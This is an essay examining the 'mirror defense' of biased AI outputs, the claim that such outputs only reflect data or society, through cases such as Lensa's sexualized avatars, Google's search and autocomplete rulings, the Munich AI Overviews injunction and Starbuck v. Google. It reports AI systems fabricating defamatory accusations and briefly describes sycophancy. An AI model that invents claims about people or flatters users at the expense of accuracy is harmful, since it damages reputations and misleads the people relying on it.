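# The mirror defense of biased or harmful AI outputs

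## What the mirror defense says and what it would have to show

The mirror defense is a reply that companies, engineers and commentators give when an AI model produces something biased or harmful. They say that neither the model nor its maker is at fault, because the output only reflects the data the model learned from, public opinion, or the person using it. Google gave a version of this reply in 2016 to complaints about its image search, and makers of chatbots and image generators have since given others. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes it as a common response to findings of bias in language models. Whether the defense is a good one depends partly on how the particular model works and partly on whether people are at fault for biased or harmful material they pass on.

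A small case from 2022 shows the usual pattern. Prisma Labs had added a feature to its photo app, Lensa, called Magic Avatars, which turned users' pictures of themselves into portraits in various art styles. A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022), an Asian woman, received 100 avatars. Sixteen showed her topless, and another 14 showed her barely dressed and in sexual poses. Her colleagues' avatars showed them as astronauts and warriors.

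Prisma answered such complaints on its website, in a passage quoted in Edenberg and Wood's *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023). Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that another company, Stability AI, had released for anyone to use. Prisma said that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered internet content: "So it reflects the biases humans incorporate into the images they produce."

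Written out as an argument, the reply looks like this:

1. The output matches a pattern in some source outside the model.
2. The pattern came from that source and not from the developer.
3. Whoever passes on a pattern faithfully is not at fault for it.
4. So neither the model nor its developer is at fault.

Anyone with enough access to the model and its data can test whether the output matches what it is said to mirror and where the pattern came from, but no measurement can settle whether accurate copying is an excuse.

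In Lensa's case the match is at least plausible. Edenberg and Wood report that a search for "Asian" in the image databases behind such models returns almost nothing but pornography. The origin of the pattern is much less clear. When the reporter told the app that she was male, she got clothed, assertive-looking avatars, and she guessed that the app gave the model different prompts for men. If she was right, some of the difference came from text that Prisma supplied. According to Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained*, the company also retrained a copy of Stable Diffusion on 10 to 20 photos from each customer, so it did more than pass along someone else's model.

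### Three things a model might reflect

People who say that a model "reflects" something often don't specify what. They may mean the world, or the text and images people have made about it. They may mean public opinion, in which case the test is whether the model's answers to opinion questions follow the distribution of answers in a population. Researchers call this calibration to public opinion. It differs from calibrated confidence, where a model that is 80% sure of its facts is right 80% of the time. Or they may mean the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) points out that commercial assistants already adapt to individuals. This adaptation can become sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

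These sources can give different figures for the same fact. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, puts the share of women among chief executives of Fortune 500 companies at about 10%. That is a base rate, the real share of a group that has some feature. The share of women in web pictures captioned "CEO" is a different number, because it depends on whom photographers shoot and which pictures websites run. If a thousand people guessed the share, their average answer would be a third number. If women made up 4% of the CEOs pictured and the average guess was 20%, an image generator that drew women 4% of the time would match the pictures but understate both the real share and the public's estimate.

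Such gaps are well documented. In 2012 a Boston startup launched StreetBump, an app that used phones' motion sensors to detect potholes and tell the city where to send repair crews. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) explains that the data undercounted potholes in poorer neighborhoods because people there were less likely to own smartphones. A model that learned perfectly from those records would still have underestimated the number of potholes in those neighborhoods.

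People's beliefs can also differ from the facts, and models can reproduce those beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting errors with errors people made before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. Because those people could not have learned their mistakes from the chatbot, this is some of the best evidence for the mirror defense's claim that the pattern comes from us. It is also evidence that a model can resemble its sources most closely where they are mistaken.

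So a defender has to name the source the outputs are supposed to reflect before anyone can check their descriptive fidelity, meaning how closely they match that source.

### Where the developer makes choices

The mirror metaphor best fits pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The developer has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. The model computes a probability for every candidate token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Image generators learn from captioned pictures by a different procedure, but they too depend on what is in their training data.

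Suppose that in the training text, the words "the surgeon washed" lead to "his" 80% of the time and to "her" 20% of the time. A perfectly trained model would assign the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which would make it a good mirror of that text.

People choose the text a language model is trained on. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) examine whose choices shaped each layer of a language model. One of their examples is C4, a large collection of web text. Its makers wanted to remove harmful material, but their filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. A model trained on C4 could reproduce the collection exactly and still give a poor picture of how Americans write.

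The developer then shapes how the model behaves, in a stage called post-training. Staff write example answers, paid raters pick the better of two answers, and further training pushes the model toward the preferred kind. Many companies also write a document setting out how the model should act. The aim is no longer to reproduce the frequencies of web text, so someone who says that a finished chatbot merely reflects the internet is describing an earlier version of the product. After training, and before the user enters a prompt, the company that deploys the model can add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users usually cannot see, and can connect the model to a search engine or a database.

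One more choice sits at the very end, and it is easy to overlook. The model yields probabilities, and some rule has to turn them into an actual word. If the developer always takes the likeliest word, the surgeon is "his" every single time, although the text had "her" in one case out of five. If the developer samples, drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities, "his" appears 80% of the time. There are settings in between. A common one, called temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

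p′(word) = p(word)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

With T at 0.5, the 0.8 for "his" becomes 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The skew for surgeons grows from 80% to about 94% without any further training. This is amplification, in which the output shows a pattern more strongly than the source does. Sampling also makes answers vary from one run to the next. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, suggests sampling as one possible reason different people got different AI summaries from Google for similar searches.

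Marin-Llobet and colleagues think amplification is typical. They also argue that some biases cannot have come from the training data. They cite experiments in which models choosing between candidates developed preferences among newly invented groups whose members were equally good, so there was no existing prejudice about these groups to copy. If that result holds generally, cleaner data will not be enough to prevent bias. Their piece is a short commentary on other people's experiments, and one of its authors owns equity in a company that works on debiasing models. I would not assume that a particular model amplifies bias without measuring it, but the results with invented groups are a real problem for the claim that bias can only come from data.

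### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the model passes all of these tests and its output matches the world exactly, it does not follow that the output is as it should be. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality describe what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. The mirror defense often makes the same jump. "Most chief executives are men" does not imply "a picture of a chief executive should show a man" without a further premise, such as that pictures ought to follow base rates. That premise may be right for a chart in a business textbook, but it is much harder to defend for a careers poster in a primary school.

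Hume's point applies to critics too. Showing that a model draws too few women relative to some statistic does not by itself show that anyone did wrong.

Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, makes a related distinction between prediction and decision. Predicting who will be re-arrested is a descriptive task, and a model may predict better by reflecting that police watch some neighborhoods more heavily than others. Deciding who should be refused bail is different, because a judge has reason to care about crimes committed, not where police patrolled. Xiang thinks many of the harms in this field come from treating decisions as if they were predictions.

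Even perfectly accurate data can lead to an unfair decision. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. Every name on the list was correct, but the boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were left without them. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

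Part of the trouble is that "bias" has several meanings, which Edenberg and Wood, a philosopher and a legal scholar, distinguish. For a statistician it is a gap between an estimate and the true value. Some philosophers use it for any departure from a standard, whether statistical, legal or moral. Members of the public who complain of bias usually mean prejudice or injustice. So an engineer can call a model unbiased because it matches the data, while a critic calls it biased because it demeans women, and both can be right. Edenberg and Wood worry in particular about the neutral sense, in which every departure from every standard counts as bias, because nobody could then get rid of bias and a company could treat the demand for unbiased systems as naive. Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly complain that talk of bias assumes a standard without stating it, and that in open-ended conversation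 with a chatbot nothing outside the conversation supplies one. It seems better to keep the word and state the standard each time.

### Justification, excuse and blaming society

In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies some or all of the responsibility. In Austin's example of a dropped tea tray, "Yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, and "Yes, but there was a wasp" is an excuse.

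Users of the mirror defense tend to switch between a justification and an excuse. "The output is accurate, so there is nothing wrong with it" is a justification, and it needs evidence of accuracy and a reason why accuracy is enough. "The output is bad, but it came from the data" is an excuse. Accuracy is irrelevant to the excuse, which requires the developer to show that they could not reasonably have known what would happen or could not have prevented it. A third version is to blame society, but this doesn't clear the developer, because more than one party can be to blame for a harm. A newspaper that accurately repeats a libel can be liable along with the person who first made it.

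The versions also get in each other's way. If the output is fine, there is nothing to blame society for.

Prisma answered that sexualized results turned up for all genders, which makes the complaint look smaller, and that the model had picked up human biases, which concedes that something was wrong but puts the source elsewhere. Edenberg and Wood object that training on unfiltered internet content was a deliberate choice, and that anyone familiar with the web could have predicted the result. Prisma did not choose the data, since Stability AI had released the model, but it did make the smaller decision to build a portrait app for the public on top of it.

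Stinson gives the general version of the objection, which is that where bias sits in a system and who is responsible for it are separate questions. Finding bias in the dataset does little to show whether the people who gathered or used the data behaved well. They were reckless if they knowingly created an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they did not know of the risk but should have. Sometimes it is hard to tell, and Stinson puts the Toronto school boards in this gray area.

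### The mirror as a criticism

Some of the people most worried about AI bias also compare AI to a mirror. Xiang likens asking whether humans or machines are more biased to asking whether a person is more beautiful than her reflection. For Xiang, the useful question is what the reflection reveals about society and what to do about it. Developers have more control over a model than over billions of people, so Xiang thinks the resemblance gives them a stronger duty to act. The mirror defense draws the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance.

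The philosopher Shannon Vallor explained the central image of her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) in an interview (Gordon and Vallor 2024). A mirror can reflect only the light that reaches it, and for an AI system that light is the training data, which over-represent men, English speakers, the wealthy and the Global North. Manufacturers also choose a mirror's coating, which determines what it magnifies or distorts. Vallor concludes that no algorithm is neutral, just as no mirror is.

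Vallor and Xiang both use the example of an American hospital algorithm for finding the patients who most needed care. Its designers used expected spending as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm ranked sicker Black patients below healthier white ones. The spending records may well have been accurate, but the designers were wrong to treat them as a measure of sickness. Once people found the mistake, the designers could revise the model. Vallor adds that developers can build systems to detect such unfair patterns as well as to repeat them.

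In *The AI Mirror*, a review of Vallor's book, Smith and Bakiner (2025) quote the claim that AI is "built to conserve the patterns of the past". They admire the mirror analogy but expect some readers to doubt that it can explain as much as Vallor wants it to. That doubt is fair, because post-training exists largely to make models behave unlike the average of their data, and a model that developers can adjust in this way is less like a mirror.

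Silk argues that if developers adjust image generators to show many more women running companies than really do, people may stop noticing how few there are. Silk writes that an algorithm is not at fault when it fails to draw a female chief executive, because "it simply reflects what it sees". But Silk also asks developers to take care over their assumptions and data, so this defense of the algorithm does not free them of responsibility.

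Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) think the whole argument is overheated. In *The Technology of Outrage*, they quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who holds that a learning algorithm can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line can, and they have some sympathy with this view. They argue that a system would have to represent its alternatives, weigh them against its preferences, decide on that basis and then act intentionally to be prejudiced as a person is. They say the systems accused of bias do not do this. They would keep "bias" as a technical term and reserve "prejudice" for persons.

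This is a reasonable point about words, though models that reason at length before answering make the contrast with persons less obvious than it was in 2024. It does very little to defend developers, because if a model cannot be at fault because it is only mathematics, any fault must lie with the people who built, tested and released it. Bridewell and colleagues themselves recommend audits and constant monitoring.

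### Four questions

To judge any use of the mirror defense, one has to ask:

1. What does the output reflect: the world, text or pictures about the world, public opinion, or the user?
2. How faithfully does it do so?
3. Does the output serve as a description, an endorsement or a decision?
4. Who could have changed it?

Lensa's source was pictures on the web, which are a poor guide to how women look or dress. Nobody in the exchange measured whether 30 sexualized avatars in 100 was more or less than one would expect from the training pictures. The purpose of the output matters more here. A customer who uploads her own photos is asking for a portrait of herself, and even an exact summary of how Asian women are depicted online doesn't give her one. To change the output, Stability AI could have filtered the data, Prisma could have tested the app on more faces before selling it, and the reporter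 could change the gender she entered. After the complaints, Prisma did make explicit images harder to generate.

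## Google search results, suggestions and AI summaries

Google has used the mirror defense since at least 2004, when it mostly listed other people's pages. It has since begun to suggest searches and write answers, but its explanation for offensive or defamatory results has stayed much the same.

### The results for "Jew" in 2004

In March 2004, Google's top result for "Jew", out of more than 1.72 million, was an antisemitic hate site called Jew Watch. David Krane, Google's director of corporate communications, said in Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004) that Google "merely reflects what is on the Web" and made no changes unless a page broke the law. In another statement, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) reproduced in April, Google said its algorithms "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web".

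Krane explained that Google judged a site's relevance by how many pages linked to it and how prominent those pages were. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had published the formula behind this, PageRank, in 1998. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, then

score(A) = (1 − d) + d × [score(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + score(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. A link from a page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links adds 0.85 × 10/5, or 1.7. A link from a page with a score of 1 and 50 outgoing links adds only 0.017. Some people's links therefore count a hundred times as much as other people's, and people without websites don't count at all. The formula also gives the same credit to a link from an article condemning a site as to a link from an admirer. PageRank was a very good way to find pages that web authors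 thought worth linking to, but "the popular opinion of the Web" is a generous name for what it measured.

By 2009 Google had dropped the appeal to popular opinion. *Google explains racist, anti-Semitic search results* (The Independent, 2009) quotes notices that Google ran beside its results for "Jew" and beside image results for Michelle Obama, which included a racist picture of her. Google now called search engines "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the Internet" and said that the general public's opinions did not affect its results. This may only have meant that complaints would not change a page's ranking. Even so, over five years Google had given two different accounts of what its results reflected.

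The company's representative also said in 2004, "We're not able to make any manual changes to the results." In another version of the reply, preserved in the online law casebook H2O, Google said it disliked the result too but could not change it because of "the objectivity of our ranking function". The claim that Google could not intervene can't have been literally true, because Krane had already made an exception for illegal pages, and he promised to alert the engineers, who might refine the algorithm.

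Brin gave a better reason for not intervening. Fortune (2016), citing Steven Levy's history of Google, says Brin was aghast at the antisemitic results but thought that imposing his own view on them would be "a bad technology practice". If Google's staff reordered results whenever they disapproved of them, users would have less reason to trust the rankings. Jonathan Bernstein, a regional director of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, partly agreed. He told the Jewish Journal that one couldn't really ask Google not to list the site.

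Brin's argument is a justification, because he argued that leaving the results alone was right. The claim that Google was unable to change them is an excuse. Google's formula ranked a hate site first, and neither Brin's argument nor Bernstein's remark shows that it belonged there. Google decided to publish a disclaimer. Within weeks, according to the Jewish news agency JTA, Jew Watch had dropped out of the results for "Jew", though people could still find it by searching for its name.

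### "Three black teenagers"

In June 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old from Virginia, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three white teenagers" brought up smiling stock photos, and "three black teenagers" brought up many police mugshots. Google said in a statement to HuffPost UK (*Three Black Teenagers*) that its image results were "a reflection of content from across the web". It said the results depended on how often types of images appeared online and how people described them, and did not express the company's own opinions.

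Antoine Allen defended Google in The Guardian's *The 'three black teenagers' search shows it is society, not Google* (2016). Allen pointed out that publishers attach a short description to each picture and Google matches searches against those descriptions. Google doesn't take or label the pictures itself. Most of the pictures for this search came from stock photographers and news sites. Stock photographers sell images of cheerful models to advertisers, who in the US and Britain mostly ask for white models. News sites publish pictures of people under arrest, and they favor stories about black suspects because fear attracts readers. Allen cited a study by the campaign group Color of Change, which found that black people made up 51% of those arrested for violent crime in New York City but that their arrests got 75% of the news coverage.

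Allen is probably right about where the pictures came from. HuffPost UK noted that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave similar results, which also suggests that the pattern did not start with Google. But Allen's figures show that crime coverage was a poor source. An image search that faithfully followed New York's crime coverage would overstate black people's share of violent-crime arrests by almost half, and even a correct share of arrests would not show what three black teenagers usually look like.

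Allen concluded that society, not Google, is racist. He wanted people to write, share and search for more positive stories about young black people. HuffPost UK reports that he saw little point in campaigning for Google to reorder the results, because barely anyone searches for the phrase. His advice is practical, but it leaves the work to everyone except Google, which ranks the pictures.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information studies scholar Safiya Noble argues that Google can't attribute its rankings to society alone, because its commercial decisions help produce them. Some years earlier, she had searched Google for "black girls" while looking for things that might interest her nieces, and the top results were pornography. Noble objects to treating a search engine like a public library, since Google sells advertising, decides what counts as relevant, and profits from the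 attention that results attract.

Some of the evidence from 2016 supports her. The news site Inquisitr, in a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 53*, found that the same search on Shutterstock, a stock photo site, brought up friendly pictures of black teenagers. Such pictures therefore existed, but Google had ranked mugshots above them. Fewer people may have published or clicked on the friendly ones, as Allen could answer, but Google chose to rank by popularity. The complaint dates back to at least 2012, when Noble published an article, filed under the same incident, about what search engines show about women.

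### Google changes its Holocaust results

Six months after Alli's video, Google did act on a similar complaint. In December 2016 the Observer, a British newspaper, drew attention to autocomplete, the feature that suggests ways to finish a search as the user types. It was offering some users "are Jews evil". Google removed the suggestion within hours of hearing about it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google removes 'are Jews evil' suggestion from autocomplete search results*.

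Google took longer to change its main search results. The top result for "Did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a white supremacist group. Roberts (2016), in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm*, reports that Google was at first reluctant to act because it wanted to preserve the integrity of its algorithms. About a week later, Google announced that it had changed the algorithms to favor "high quality, credible content". Stormfront's page dropped in the rankings, and a page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum became the top result.

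Google may not have caused all of this. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered Google for years, pointed out that the controversy had changed what people were searching for and that new websites were competing for the query. Google also said it had made general changes and had not demoted individual sites, so it could claim to have kept the principle that Brin defended in 2004.

Even so, the episode weakens the excuse that Google could do nothing. The company could improve the results without picking out pages by hand, and it did so once the criticism was loud enough. It also admitted to a mistake of its own when its spokesperson said of judging which pages best answer a query, "We don't always get it right." If Google merely reflected the web, it would not be making such judgments.

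### The German ruling on autocomplete

By then Germany's highest civil court had considered whether Google was responsible for its search suggestions. The claimants were a company that sold nutrition products and cosmetics, and its founder. According to Jones Day's *Two Interesting German Decisions on Internet Law*, the founder discovered in 2010 that google.de suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" to searches for his name. He said he had no connection with either, and none of the search results linked him to them.

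Google argued that the suggestions came from what other users had searched for and were not statements by Google. Panopticon's *Google* explains that these were the words people most often searched for together with his name, because of rumors that he denied. The suggestions were therefore probably an accurate record of what people typed, but by his account what they hinted about him was false. They could also introduce the rumors to people who had never heard them, and if those people clicked to find out more, they would add to the number of searches.

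Two lower courts sided with Google. On May 14, 2013, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the appeal court's decision and sent the case back for reconsideration, telling the lower court which principles to apply. It did not itself order Google to pay damages or find that the suggestions were untrue.

The first was that the suggestions were Google's own content. German law gave some protection to services that store or transmit information for other people. According to Stanford WILMap's summary, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, the court held that Google did not qualify because autocomplete creates new data from users' behavior. Google's program analyzed millions of searches to find words that went together, then showed the combinations to people who had not asked for them.

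The court nevertheless limited what Google had to do. It treated any wrong by Google as a failure to prevent harm, because the software was lawful and the danger came from how people used it. Under German law, someone is liable for failing to prevent harm only if prevention was possible and could reasonably be expected. The judges thought it unreasonable to make Google check every suggestion in advance. But once someone told Google that a suggestion violated their rights, Google had to remove it and prevent a repeat.

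The 2013 court rejected Google's argument that the suggestions were not its own content, but still gave Google some of the protection that argument would have provided. Google was liable for its suggestions only once it knew about the problem.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short answers written by a language model and displayed with search results. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on two of them in a case concerning two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). In January, someone had searched for the name of the companies' online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

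The first overview opened with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid detection, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The second, six days later, added that the company sent surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember.

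Google had apparently confused the publishers with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different company and did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those businesses. The publishers swore that there was no connection, Google offered no evidence of one, and the court treated the claim as untrue.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displayed other people's information. It also submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about undelivered subscriptions, poor service and unjustified reminders. But the court observed that the reviews were about bad service and that none of the reviewers described being tricked into a subscription. Anonymous reviews were also not proof that their contents were true. To the extent that Google had drawn on them, it had turned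 them into its own assertions.

The judges treated the overviews as Google's statements for several reasons. The model's answer used its own wording, organized the material under headings that appeared on none of the cited sites, and included claims that none of those sites made. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The overview also answered the user's question, unlike autocomplete, which had only suggested possible questions.

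Google then argued that the links showed users that the summary was based on other people's pages, and that users knew they had to check AI-generated text. The court replied that the summary went beyond those pages, so they could not be its source in any case. It added that being able to check a false statement does not normally free the person who made it from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. A publisher can be liable for a complete claim in a front-page headline even if the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The overview was just as self-contained, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that Google's argument weakened the case for its own product, since a summary that users must check link by link would not save them much time.

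The ruling is less clear than some accounts suggest about whether Google's duty again began only on notice. The court said that one might consider requiring notice before Google had to check a particular statement, but it did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at the email address they had used and sent them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 produced a very similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, as the rule for ordinary search results does.

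The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awards no damages. The court rejected some of the publishers' requests, including one to ban the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. It applied a form of liability that does not depend on fault, so the judges held that the statements were Google's and that Google had to stop making them, without finding that Google had behaved badly.

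Google was preparing an appeal in mid-June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Google publicly repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the decision as part of a pattern. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted such liability in principle under competition law. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation, to a chatbot's fabrications. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's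 output. That conclusion is too broad for now, because the cases rest on different statutes and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

### Section 230 and scam ads

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 put a version of the mirror defense into American law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the injured person can sue the user but generally can't sue Facebook, even after complaining to it. The protection doesn't cover the service's own content. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information as one of its providers, so a company can lose the protection by helping to write something.

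On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued two rulings that show where that line might fall. Both suits were about fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms. Swindlers used the ads to persuade people to buy obscure Chinese stocks, which pushed up the price, and then sold their own shares. The law professor Eric Goldman compares the rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

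In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to accompany an advertiser's message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the swindlers' input, but said the language "is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads to more people. Seeborg dismissed that case under Section 230 because the swindlers alone had decided what was in the ads and Meta's distribution tools treated all content alike.

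Neither decision established what Meta had done. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. *Bouck* got further because its plaintiffs alleged that Meta had helped write the ads.

Seeborg also rejected Meta's related argument that no employee had seen how suspicious the ads looked because software had reviewed them. He answered that Meta had chosen to have a program do the first check and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman finds this reasoning superficial because companies now rely on machines for much of their screening, and courts have yet to work out when a machine "knows" something. Goldman is right that this question is unresolved, but if automated review always counted as ignorance, a company could avoid knowing about any fraud by automating its review.

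On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' case on other grounds. A 1998 federal law blocks many state-law suits over false statements in securities trading. If Meta had helped write the ads, as the plaintiffs had argued to get past Section 230, they were suing Meta over false statements that led them to buy stock. In July another judge in the same district rejected two similar suits for the same reason. The March ruling shows how one judge reads Section 230, but nobody has yet had to pay because of it. Courts have become more hesitant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at this early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

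### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI products made about him between August 14 and October 17 of that year. They include an accusation of sexual assault and claims that he had a criminal record and was at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says the AI made up all of these claims and the sources it cited. Google has not argued that the statements are true.

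If that account is right, the AI was not reflecting anybody. There was no article to summarize and no rumor to repeat.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage to himself, had not shown who received the statements, and had not alleged "actual malice". Public figures who sue for defamation in the US must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google's arguments did not include Section 230 or any claim that its AI had reflected the web.

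Notice matters here too, but differently than in the German cases. Starbuck says he publicly alerted Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to it on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first statement on his list came two days after the second letter. If he can prove that Google knew its products were inventing crimes about him and let them continue, that would help him show recklessness. But the court has not seen the letters and does not know which statements they complained about.

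Starbuck alleges that the AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google deliberately built in a bias against its political opponents. His evidence for these claims is odd because it came from the chatbot itself. Google objected to the first claim, arguing that he was asking the court to trust a system whose unreliability was the point of his lawsuit. Adams called the theory of engineered bias sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

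Delaware's standard at this stage is very low, since a plaintiff needs only a conceivable way to win. Google also assumed for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that either. Starbuck may continue with the case, but we can infer little from the ruling about whether he will win.

### From passing on to authoring

These cases can be roughly ranked by how much Google contributed. A search result points to other people's words, a suggestion combines what many people typed, and an AI summary can contain sentences that nobody else wrote. A simple test is to ask what would have happened without the product. Jew Watch would still have been online without Google's results. Without autocomplete, people would still have searched for the German businessman and "fraud", but a stranger typing his name would not have seen the word. Without the AI Overviews, going by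 the court's findings, nobody would have linked the Munich publishers to those other businesses.

Ordinary search results are harder to place on this scale, because Google ranks them. Alli was complaining about the contrast between two pages of results, and no photographer or news editor had put those pages together. Ranking can create an impression that none of the sources gives. In a 2018 decision that the Munich judges discuss, the Federal Court of Justice treated ordinary search results leniently because the internet depends so much on search engines and checking every page would be impractical. Those are good reasons not to hold Google liable for everything it links to, but the ranking is still Google's own work.

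The Munich court thought that neither reason applied to AI summaries. People can use the web without them, and Google can compare a summary with the few pages it cites without contacting anyone, which is far easier than finding out whether a stranger's website is accurate. So when Google writes a summary instead of only linking to pages, it takes on more of the authorship and can more easily check for one common kind of error, a claim that the cited pages don't support. This check would not catch a summary that accurately repeated a false accusation, but the injured person could then at least pursue the original accuser.

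The websites behind the overview had never made the false claims, so the publishers had no one to sue but Google. If a company only passes on someone else's words and the mirror defense succeeds, the injured person can still turn to whoever wrote them. Extending the defense to AI summaries would leave people with no one to hold responsible for false claims that the company's model composed, which is probably the best argument against doing so.

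Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible. They offered no evidence, and the court gave the claim no weight, but a milder version is plausible. A company that risks an injunction over every unflattering summary might stop summarizing complaints about businesses, including true ones about scams. A duty that starts only when the company is notified, as the 2013 court required for autocomplete, would reduce that risk, but some people would see a false accusation before anyone had to check it.

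## The photo tool that turned Obama white and the claim that bias lies in the data

In June 2020 someone put a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into PULSE, a program that makes sharp portraits from blurred ones, and got back a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the result to the program's dependence on photos of mostly white people. LeCun had not built PULSE, but many developers defend their own systems the same way. Stinson writes that AI researchers commonly blame bias on people or data, and prefer to blame data.

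### How PULSE invents a face

Five researchers at Duke University built *PULSE*, which enlarged pictures from as little as 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). At that scale, each pixel of the blurred picture has to become 4,096 pixels. The blurred picture doesn't contain enough information to fill them, because a huge number of different faces would shrink to the same 256 colored squares.

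Earlier programs learned from pairs of sharp and blurred photos, and their training penalized the squared difference between each output and the original. When many originals are possible, the average of them all minimizes the expected penalty, but it looks smeared. Menon and colleagues wanted realistic faces, so they looked for any sharp face that would match the low-resolution photo when shrunk, rather than trying to recover the original.

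They got their faces from StyleGAN, a generator built by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. It turns a list of numbers into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. PULSE starts with a random list, uses StyleGAN to generate a face, shrinks the picture and measures how much the result differs from the blurred input. Then it adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. It returns the face after 100 rounds, which take about five seconds. The search stays close to the kinds of lists StyleGAN received in training, because others tend to produce pictures that don't look like faces.

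This procedure does not identify the person in the photo. A photo of a light-skinned man in dim light can shrink to much the same squares as one of a dark-skinned man in bright light, and StyleGAN generates far more white faces than Black faces. Its training set, FFHQ, contains 70,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) paid people to label a random 1,000 of these photos, and the labelers classed 69% of the faces as white and 4% as Black.

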